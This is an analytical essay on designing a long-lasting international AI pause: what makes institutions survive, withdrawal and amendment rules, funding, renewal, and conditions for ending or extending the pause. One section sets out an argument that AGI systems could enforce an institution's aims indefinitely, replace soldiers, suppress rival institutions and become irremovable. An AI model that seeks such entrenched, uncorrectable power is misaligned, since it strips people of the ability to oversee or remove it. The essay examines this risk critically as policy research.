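Institutions of most kinds are unlikely to last a century, but a few of each kind last far longer than the rest. If design explains part of the difference, the founders of a pause could copy the features that help. The institution would also have to keep to its purpose, and the features that help it survive do not always help with that.

### What long-lived organisations have in common

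Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, compared 150 international organisations founded since 1815. They found that staff size was the clearest predictor of survival, though they had expected organisations with flexible treaties to last longer because these could adapt. After 1945, organisations with more than 50 permanent staff ceased to exist at about a ninth of the rate of smaller ones, other things being equal. The only four large organisations in the sample that ceased to exist were the League of Nations, the Soviet bloc's economic organisation, the commission that ran the Allied occupation of the Rhineland, and a computing body that lost out to UNESCO.

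A large staff can broker compromises between governments and look for money elsewhere when one of them stops paying. After the United States cut off the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency kept going by lobbying other countries to give more. CORDIS's *Who gets to live forever?*, which summarises a wider project that included about 140 interviews, adds that staff need good leaders, a clear structure and allies outside the organisation.

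Size may be partly a result of success, since governments hire more people for organisations they already value. The measurement may also exaggerate the effect of size. Debre and Dijkstra lacked exact staff numbers for 50 of the 150 organisations, mostly defunct ones, and counted a body as small if the literature on it gave no sign of a large staff. They may therefore have counted some larger but poorly documented organisations as small.

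*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) finds that organisations with few members or weak central structures are especially likely to die. Young organisations are already at greater risk, and war adds to it. Between 1939 and 1949, 55% of organisations less than ten years old ended, compared with about 27% of all organisations. Technical bodies survived wars much better than others, probably because countries at war still need weather reports and common standards.

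This suggests giving an AI inspectorate some technical work that its members would miss, such as setting security standards for data centres. Debre and Dijkstra also found some evidence that bodies with a single task become more vulnerable with age. But extra tasks could distract the inspectorate from the pause, and governments might keep it for its other services after it had stopped finding violations. A large staff would also have a reason to oppose ending the pause, even once that was safe, because their jobs and pensions would be at risk.

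### When members leave

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 organisations and found that neither a single withdrawal nor several at once significantly raised the risk of an organisation's death. Their earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had found that the risk tripled when a third of the members left. The draft included two tiny organisations that could not lose members without ceasing to count as organisations, and the published study left them out.

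An international organisation's survival depends partly on which members leave. Organisations that lost a founding member were about five times as likely to die in the following year, though sometimes the departure and the death had the same cause, as when the Cold War ended and the Warsaw Pact broke up. Losing an economically powerful member seems less dangerous, since only five of the 51 organisations that lost one later died. Many countries that leave also rejoin, and *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) describes withdrawal as a move that governments often use to press for changes, despite its drawbacks for them.

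This would be little reassurance for supporters of an AI pause. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 because the commission would not lift its 1986 moratorium on commercial whaling. The commission survived, but Japan resumed commercial whaling. A moratorium that most countries obey still saves whales, whereas an AI pause without the United States or China might achieve very little. The International Bauxite Association is a closer parallel. Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave, and the remaining members had too little of the market to carry on.

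A treaty can at least slow a country's withdrawal. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. A pause treaty could require more notice than the time needed to build dangerous AI, with inspectors staying in the country throughout the notice period. A government determined to race could expel them, but the other members would then know what it was doing.

If the inspectorate itself closed, another body might take over. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, traced 26 major organisations that had ended. Successors fully replaced nine of them and took over parts of another twelve, while five had no successor. But handovers can be slow and incomplete. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome stopped working around 1939, and its successor, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, inherited its library and archives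 but not its staff. Even a gap of two or three years could give someone time to build dangerous AI. The founders of a pause could name a successor in the treaty and store copies of inspection records in several countries. However, a ready successor would also make it easier for governments to close an inspectorate they found too strict.

### Fixed rules or easy amendment

The technical limits in a pause have to change as methods improve, but rules that are easy to amend are also easy to weaken. The evidence on whether flexibility helps institutions last is mixed. Debre and Dijkstra found that clauses on amendment, expiry and withdrawal had no significant effect on whether organisations survived, but Elkins and colleagues found that national constitutions tend to last longer if they are easier to amend.

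One compromise is to let a simple majority tighten the limits but require a much larger one to loosen them. Debre and Dijkstra's results on voting give this some support. For about the first ten years, organisations that decided by majority vote were more likely to die than those that needed consensus, but after that they were less likely to. Members of a pause might therefore decide by consensus at first and move to majority voting once they trusted the system. But a government might refuse to join if it could be outvoted on stricter limits and would then struggle to get them loosened.

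The ban on mining in Antarctica shows how hard it can be to loosen a rule. Governments first negotiated a convention that would have allowed regulated mining, but Australia and France refused to ratify it. In 1991 they and others signed the Madrid Protocol instead, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research and took effect in 1998. The ban has no expiry date, though many people think it ends in 2048. Until then, every state with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty must agree to any change. After that, any of those states can call a review conference. Three quarters of them would then have to ratify a change, including all 26 that had votes in 1991, and the ban would stay until binding rules on mining were in force. If each of the 26 had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the chance of all 26 agreeing would be about 6%.

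The protocol also lets any member leave, with two years' notice, if a review conference adopts a change that has not taken effect within three years. This may have made the strict rules easier to accept, but it means that a country determined to mine could eventually do so legally. The ban has lasted nearly 29 years without a serious test, because mining in Antarctica would be extremely expensive. Governments would give up far more by stopping AI development than by not mining Antarctica, so an equally rigid rule might lead them to withdraw.

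### Renewal or permanence

Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living and that every constitution should expire after 19 years, which is also the median lifespan of constitutions since then. If a pause had to be renewed regularly, each generation would have to consider the reasons for it and consent to it for it to continue. Renewal would also give opponents regular chances to end the pause by doing nothing. When the treaty behind the International Tin Council expired in 1982, the United States and Brazil left by not signing the next one.

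If members had to renew a pause every ten years and each renewal had a 95% chance of succeeding, the pause would have a 60% chance of lasting a century (ten renewals) and a 21% chance of lasting three centuries (thirty renewals). Renewing it every 25 years, with the same odds each time, would raise these chances to 81% and 54%. But the odds might be worse after a longer gap, because complaints would have longer to build up.

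The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely while keeping a review conference every five years. A pause could have compulsory reviews and no expiry date from the start. People would still have to discuss it, but if they deadlocked, it would stay in place. The disadvantage is that later generations would live under a rule that they never chose and might not have the votes to change.

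### One inspectorate or several

A single inspectorate is easier to run than two, but a government that bribed or infiltrated it could defeat the whole system. Argentina and Brazil have used two since the 1990s. Their joint agency, ABACC, and the International Atomic Energy Agency both inspect nuclear sites in the two countries.

Adding institutions makes a pause more durable if any one of them can sustain it alone, but less durable if all of them have to survive. If three inspectorates each had an independent 40% chance of lasting a century, there would be a 78% chance that at least one did, though their chances might not be independent, since a world war could destroy all three.

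A training run should need approval from every inspectorate, because if any one could approve it, developers would go to the most lenient. Requiring unanimity prevents a captured inspectorate from approving a run alone, but it also allows a stubborn one to block useful medical work. Governments may also be tempted to save money by closing one of the duplicate inspectorates, especially after decades without a violation.

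### Money that does not depend on yearly votes

When the United States left the UN's industrial development organisation in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget and had to cut staff. An AI inspectorate that relied on a few large contributors would face the same danger, and a government under investigation could threaten to stop paying.

An endowment would protect the inspectorate better. If inspections cost $1 billion a year and investments earned 3% above inflation, it would need about $33 billion. A fee on AI chips would be easier to set up, but it would give the inspectorate a reason to want more chips in the world. Financial independence makes an organisation harder to correct if it becomes wasteful or oppressive.

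A dedicated fund does not guarantee an institution money if politicians still control the spending. From 1983, US power companies paid a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a fund for permanent waste disposal. The fund grew to more than $40 billion, but Congress had to approve spending from it every year. The money kept accumulating after Congress stopped paying for the planned repository.

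### Remembering the reason

If a pause worked, people would see no AI disasters, and after a few generations they might wonder what it was for. Written warnings can help. In the Japanese hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone put up after a tsunami in 1933 carries a warning not to build below it. Residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. Many other coastal towns had similar stones and built on low ground anyway.

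Practice may preserve knowledge better than writing. Carpenters have rebuilt the Ise shrine in Japan about every twenty years since the seventh century, except for a gap of more than a hundred years around a period of civil war, and people who work on one rebuilding learn how to do the next. Inspectors could similarly keep retesting old AI models and publishing how the models fail. But those models would be too weak to show the worst dangers, and researchers who fully understood the dangers might also know how to build the forbidden systems. The institution would have to teach people enough to take the risk seriously without teaching them how to build those systems.

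### A standard for a million years

The United States has a safety rule that covers a million years. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to set radiation standards for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, based on advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that the highest doses might come hundreds of thousands of years in the future, and that scientists could assess the site's geology over about a million years. The agency nevertheless chose a compliance period of 10,000 years, and in 2004 a federal court rejected it for departing from the Academy's advice. The 2008 standard limits a nearby resident's yearly dose to 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem after that, up to a million years. Americans receive about 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

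Under this rule, the repository's designers have to show in advance, with models of rock, water and metal, that the site would meet the limits, so no institution has to last a million years. They may assume that society and technology stay as they are. Under the US standards for other repositories of this kind, which cover thousands of years, designers cannot count on guards or other active controls for more than 100 years after disposal.

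An AI pause would need people to keep watch throughout. Scarce chips and hard-to-build factories would slow violators, much as the rock at the proposed Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository would slow radioactive water, but violators, unlike the waste, would look for ways around these barriers. The repository also shows that planning for the long term does little to secure political support. Nevada had opposed it for decades, and the Obama administration moved to cancel it in 2010, two years after the Environmental Protection Agency finished the million-year standard.

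### Representing people who are not yet born

In 2015, Wales passed a law to represent future people in government. It requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and a Future Generations Commissioner reviews how well they do it. Public bodies have to publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations but can refuse to follow them. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The government cited the road's cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe influenced the decision.

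Offices that represent future generations are easy to remove. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001, left the post empty after the first term ended in 2006 and later abolished it. Hungary merged its independent commissioner into the general ombudsman's office in 2012. An office that could block an AI project worth billions would have more powerful opponents than either of these did.

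In 2021 the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed stronger measures, including government research institutes and archivists concerned with the long term, assessments of how laws would affect posterity, citizens' assemblies on the future, and a legislative chamber to represent future generations. In a pause, the archivists could preserve the reasons for it, and the chamber could have a veto over loosening the limits. But nobody can ask future people what they want, so members of the chamber might defend the pause because extinction would be the worst outcome for posterity, or oppose it because people in 2200 would want cures that only stronger AI could find. Members would also have interests of their own, and voters who came to resent the chamber could abolish it.

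### How advanced AI could keep an institution going

All these designs depend on people, who die, change their minds and disobey orders. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that an institution could largely escape this dependence by using artificial general intelligence (AGI). They mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, so it need not be superintelligent.

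Their argument begins with the institution's purpose. A written constitution leaves later readers to guess what its founders would have thought about new problems. An AI system could store the founders' aims in far more detail and judge cases they never considered. Keeping many copies protects the aims from damage. If each copy had an independent 1% chance of being corrupted, the chance that most were corrupted would be about 0.03% with three copies and less than one in a billion with eleven.

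AI systems would then do the institution's work, including its policing and defence. As they learned from experience, their values might drift. To catch this, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, explain the situation and ask what to do. It could also put difficult questions to several copies with different experiences and follow the majority. A very cautious institution could halt technological progress and some kinds of philosophy, so that its systems never faced a situation they might misjudge.

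Finally, the institution would need to be safe from attack. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it uncontested dominance, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building powerful weapons or a rival institution. With copies in many places and energy sources that did not need sunlight, it could survive natural disasters too. The three researchers conclude that it could pursue its aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years. One aim they mention is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, which would be similar to a ban on superintelligence.

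They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid, but are less sure that AI systems would faithfully carry out the founders' aims, since nobody has solved alignment. Extra copies do not help much with this problem. Majority voting corrects independent errors, but copies trained in the same way could share a fault. If there were a 1% chance that all of them had it, using eleven copies instead of one would not reduce that risk.

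The best-known way to enforce a million-year pause therefore requires governments to build AGI, the technology the pause is meant to hold back, and trust it with more power than any state has ever had. Doing this before solving alignment would take the risk the pause was supposed to prevent, while waiting until alignment was solved would remove the most common reason for pausing. The idea makes more sense for people who want to delay superintelligence for other reasons, such as a long reflection, and would accept AGI enforcing the pause. Forethought also considers it plausible that AI well below human ability in some areas would be enough. Existing systems could help inspectors search records and notice anomalies, but people would still have to do much of the work.

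The same methods could keep a bad regime in power. The causes that have ended past regimes would no longer be reliable:

| What has ended or changed regimes | Example | How AGI could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Nazi Germany's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government would have no foreign rivals |
| Death of leaders | New Soviet leaders brought new ideas | AI systems need not age or die |
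| New technology | Printing helped to spread Protestantism | A dominant regime could control or halt new technology |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | AI systems could replace the soldiers |

Today, people living under an oppressive pause could hope that one of these would eventually free them. The three researchers recognise that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. They suggest an institution might resist all change except approved kinds, such as change through democratic votes or moral reflection. That would be much better than fixed aims, but the AI would have to judge which votes were genuine, and people who disagreed could not overrule it.

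Lock-in could also happen gradually. The three researchers point out that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to become stable for centuries. A pause authority that handed its inspections, its courts and eventually its security forces to AI, each time for good practical reasons, could become impossible to remove even though no government had voted for that.

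## How a long pause would end

A pause can end because the danger has passed, or because governments give up on it before then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines the exit rules of past agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of these agreements contains a test for deciding that it has achieved its purpose. Their exit rules mostly set out how a country can leave while that purpose is still unmet.

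This omission does little harm in a ban on biological weapons, since hardly anyone loses if the ban lasts forever. An AI pause would delay medical advances and economic growth as well as dangers, so its members would want to know from the start what conditions would end it.

### Tests for relaxing the limits

A *relaxation condition* is a test, written into an agreement, that the parties must meet before they loosen its limits. Finke imagines governments using such conditions to raise a cap on training compute in steps, until the cap is so high that the agreement has in effect ended. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some countries outside the agreement could still build frontier AI, and that no member can switch off another's chips. Four standards then apply to any condition:

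- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies work to satisfy its wording and opponents of AI work to stop them.
- *Verifiability* is how easily all the parties can agree, on evidence they trust, that they have met it.
- *Sovereignty* is how much freedom it leaves a government to change its mind.
- *Precedent* is how well similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

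Finke gives these grades:

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Low or medium |
| Fixed term | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Individual withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Expert consensus or solved technical problems | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
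| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Finke grades expert consensus and solved technical problems together, and rates the precedent for a pause with no condition for ending it as low in one passage and medium in another. Finke expects that if governments feared AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, they would care most about accuracy, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

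An agreement that sets no condition for ending, like the United Nations Charter, need not last forever. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties to any treaty can end it if they all consent. A party may also be able to leave after a fundamental change in circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks this might apply if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

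It is easy to check whether a fixed term has ended, but the passing of five or fifty years is no evidence that AI has become safe. Developers who expected the pause to end on schedule could also spend its last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure.

When one country withdraws from a treaty, this shows only that its government has changed its mind. The United States used an "extraordinary events" clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many countries still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Finke argues that governments without a legal way out are more likely to break the rules. That may be true of some, but the Soviet Union could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice and instead stayed and cheated. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter and keeps a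 country at war bound until the war ends. A similar rule would suit an AI pause, because leaders would be most tempted to build stronger AI during a war, but no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty.

### Expert judgement and solved problems

A council of experts could estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject its answer because they were more or less cautious than the experts, or because they gave more weight to unemployment and less to rogue AI.

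The council's task would be narrower if it judged only whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke describes three candidates: a mathematical proof that a system cannot produce certain harmful outputs, a system that withstands determined attack, and a full explanation of a model's outputs in concepts people can understand. Finke considers none of them sufficient by itself.

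The record so far shows that a pass could be misleading. In one test that Finke cites, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected system on ten cases, and nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The third candidate also now looks more distant, since two leading interpretability teams have stopped making a full understanding of models their main aim, Google DeepMind's in 2025 and Anthropic's in December 2026.

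Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting their limits, including an alignment field with years of success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a global AI project under international monitoring. But researchers would have to build that track record on the weaker systems that the pause allowed. A lack of accidents would also be evidence only about those systems, and people who wanted the pause to continue could cause accidents on purpose.

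A long pause also gives officials more chances to approve a dangerous system by mistake. If the chance of this were 1% each year, the chance of it happening at least once would be about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century. A test that is good enough for a short pause may therefore be far too weak for a long one.

### Setting the conditions later

Finke recommends that governments start the pause before they agree on how to end it. Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed mainly to research and agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too fast for governments to wait for the research, so Finke would impose limits at once and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

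The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. Members would have to approve the conditions, because Finke expects some governments to fear AI much more than others and does not want the organisation to impose a test that is too lax or too strict. If members had not agreed on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

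This makes it easy for a reluctant government to leave the pause by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing to extend the agreement. Finke suggests the consent of a chosen group of members might be enough, which would stop a small country from blocking progress but probably not the United States or China.

Members could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases the four months on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit and starts building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to resume development in time to stay ahead. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, although the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice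 periods in an earlier study of 86 agreements. If no outside country could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Even a four-month notice period could become too long. In Gan's example, where compute keeps growing, a follower needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader at the start of the pause, but less than six after two years. A member that then had to wait four months before leaving would use up most of that time. But a shorter notice period would give the other members less warning if the departing country was the one they feared.

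### If the pause ends too suddenly

Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire includes ending in a sudden burst of development and never ending at all, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*.

The burst could come from *compute overhang*, computing power that piles up during a pause because nobody may use it for training. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every two years during a ten-year pause, developers would restart with 32 times as much compute. By Kokotajlo's rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in compute makes research ten times as fast, they would make a year's worth of progress in about nine weeks. After a thirty-year pause with the same growth, it would take them two days. Other bottlenecks would surely slow them down by then, and they would have to take chips away from people using existing AI, but governments would still have far less time to react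 than before the pause.

A pause can reduce risk even if development is faster afterward. Gan considers a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month climb from AI that automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts. In this scenario, the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. People use a fairly harmless model during the pause, and developers then pass through the dangerous levels more quickly, so each dangerous model is in use for less time. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk because people use a dangerous model during it.

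The result assumes that a given advance in capability is equally dangerous whether developers make it in a week or a year. Gan notes that a pause could add risk if danger rose faster than the speed of progress. That seems likely after a long pause, since nine weeks leaves little time to test a year's worth of new models and learn from their failures.

Toby Ord's remedy is to limit growth in the number of chips. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, he points out that if ASML stopped making its most advanced chipmaking machines, chip factories could keep using the machines they had but might be unable to increase their yearly output. If yearly output stayed at half of today's stock, chips lasted six years and designs did not improve, the stock would level off at three times its present size. A year's worth of progress after the pause would then take about seven months instead of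 nine weeks. This would work only while ASML had no competitor, and China already has a prototype of such a machine.

Ord's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised another danger, which limits on chips would not remove. While the leaders waited at the ceiling, other companies could catch up, so more competitors would be ready to race when the pause ended. Ord agreed that this could happen.

Governments could reduce both dangers by raising the compute limit gradually. Doubling it every year would release a 32-fold overhang over five years. Inspectors would have to keep working throughout, and every member would have to trust that the others were not moving faster.

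A pause can end gradually only if governments choose when to end it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* relays the argument that a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the race between countries might then resume on worse terms than before. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes Plan A's main safeguard, which is to let rivals destroy the compute that each has added since the deal. Nobody has tried anything like this, and it would have to work when the rivals trusted each other least.

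### If the pause never ends

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett expects governments to extend a pause by default, because companies may never be able to prove that a new system is safe and because a growing overhang would make lifting the pause look more dangerous. He thinks other groups, such as workers who fear for their jobs or people who like the world as it is, could also push for an extension.

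The length of a pause depends heavily on how strict the safety test is. Suppose that the risk of launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 2% a year. The pause would last about 115 years if the test allowed a 5% risk, and about 196 years if it allowed a 1% risk. A limit of one in a million would take about 656 years to reach, and a test that required certainty would never be met.

Few supporters of a pause need to demand certainty. Ord favours the normal standards of evidence for imposing large risks on strangers, an idea he credits to Yoshua Bengio. One reader replied to Barnett that a pause of decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure of safety. These are good reasons for governments to choose an achievable test, but they might not choose one, because an official who approved a disaster would get more blame than one who delayed a cure.

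Barnett thinks the pause might also last because, over centuries, people living under a stable worldwide regime could come to see technological stagnation as natural and desirable. He does not find a permanent pause particularly plausible, but thinks the possibility is worth considering.

A pause on frontier AI would not immediately cause stagnation. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving points out in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that people are far from making full use of existing models and could spend years learning to use them better. That answers the worry about stagnation for a pause of a decade or so, but it does much less for a pause of three centuries, especially if enforcing it also meant freezing chip design and parts of computer science.

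### Ord's case for a moratorium

Ord accepts much of the risk that the ban will last, because he thinks development should resume only after a positive decision. He compares this to a parent who rules out skydiving but could change their mind if their child showed good evidence that it was safe. He does not want to give companies a complete checklist, because perhaps nobody knows yet what belongs on it. He also wants superintelligence to have the support of at least half the people on Earth, most of whom have hardly thought about it.

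The choice of default matters most when governments disagree. Suppose that when a review is due, the United States and China each have an independent 50% chance of wanting to resume development. If the pause continues unless both agree to lift it, it has a 25% chance of ending. If it expires unless both agree to extend it, it has a 75% chance of ending.

Ord's default is safer as long as a mistaken extension can be corrected at the next review, because nobody can correct a launch that kills everyone. But it also makes Barnett's permanent pause more likely. If Ord is right that a moratorium gets easier to maintain as people get used to it, it would also get harder to lift, even after AI had become safe. Compulsory reviews would keep the question open, but they could not make people who were content with the moratorium want to lift it.

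### Whether a permanent pause would be a catastrophe

Whether never building superintelligence counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's potential is and whether people could achieve it by themselves.

Some people think the best future would contain vast numbers of flourishing minds spread across the galaxies, and that only superintelligence could create it. In their view, a permanent pause would lose nearly all of the future's value. Barnett therefore finds it paradoxical that people who worry about existential risk would support a regime with a significant chance of causing that loss. Others think people could settle the galaxies without superintelligence, only more slowly, in which case a permanent pause might lose very little.

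The loss from a permanent pause also looks small to someone who mainly wants people to go on living good lives and governing themselves. Ord says it is not clear that people want superintelligence at all, at least for the foreseeable future, and he worries about condemning later generations to live under its rule. On that view, a permanent pause might protect humanity's potential.

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster development largely because he expects it to bring better medicine and greater wealth to billions of living people. If only the interests of people now alive count, a hundred-year pause is almost as bad as a permanent one, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. Someone who cares about the next billion years would see a permanent pause as a disaster but a hundred-year pause as a very small loss.

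A civilisation that never built superintelligence would also remain exposed to other existential dangers. Ord's estimates imply a yearly risk of about 0.09% from these, which would give it an even chance of lasting about 770 years before a catastrophe. A permanent pause could turn out well in the long run only if people made those dangers much rarer.

Even someone who considers a permanent pause as bad as extinction could support a moratorium. In the earlier example, a 118-year wait raises civilisation's chance of a good outcome from 50% to 85%, so on that view the moratorium would still be worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 41%. If a lasting human civilisation without superintelligence would be more than half as good as one with it, the moratorium would be worthwhile however likely it was to become permanent.
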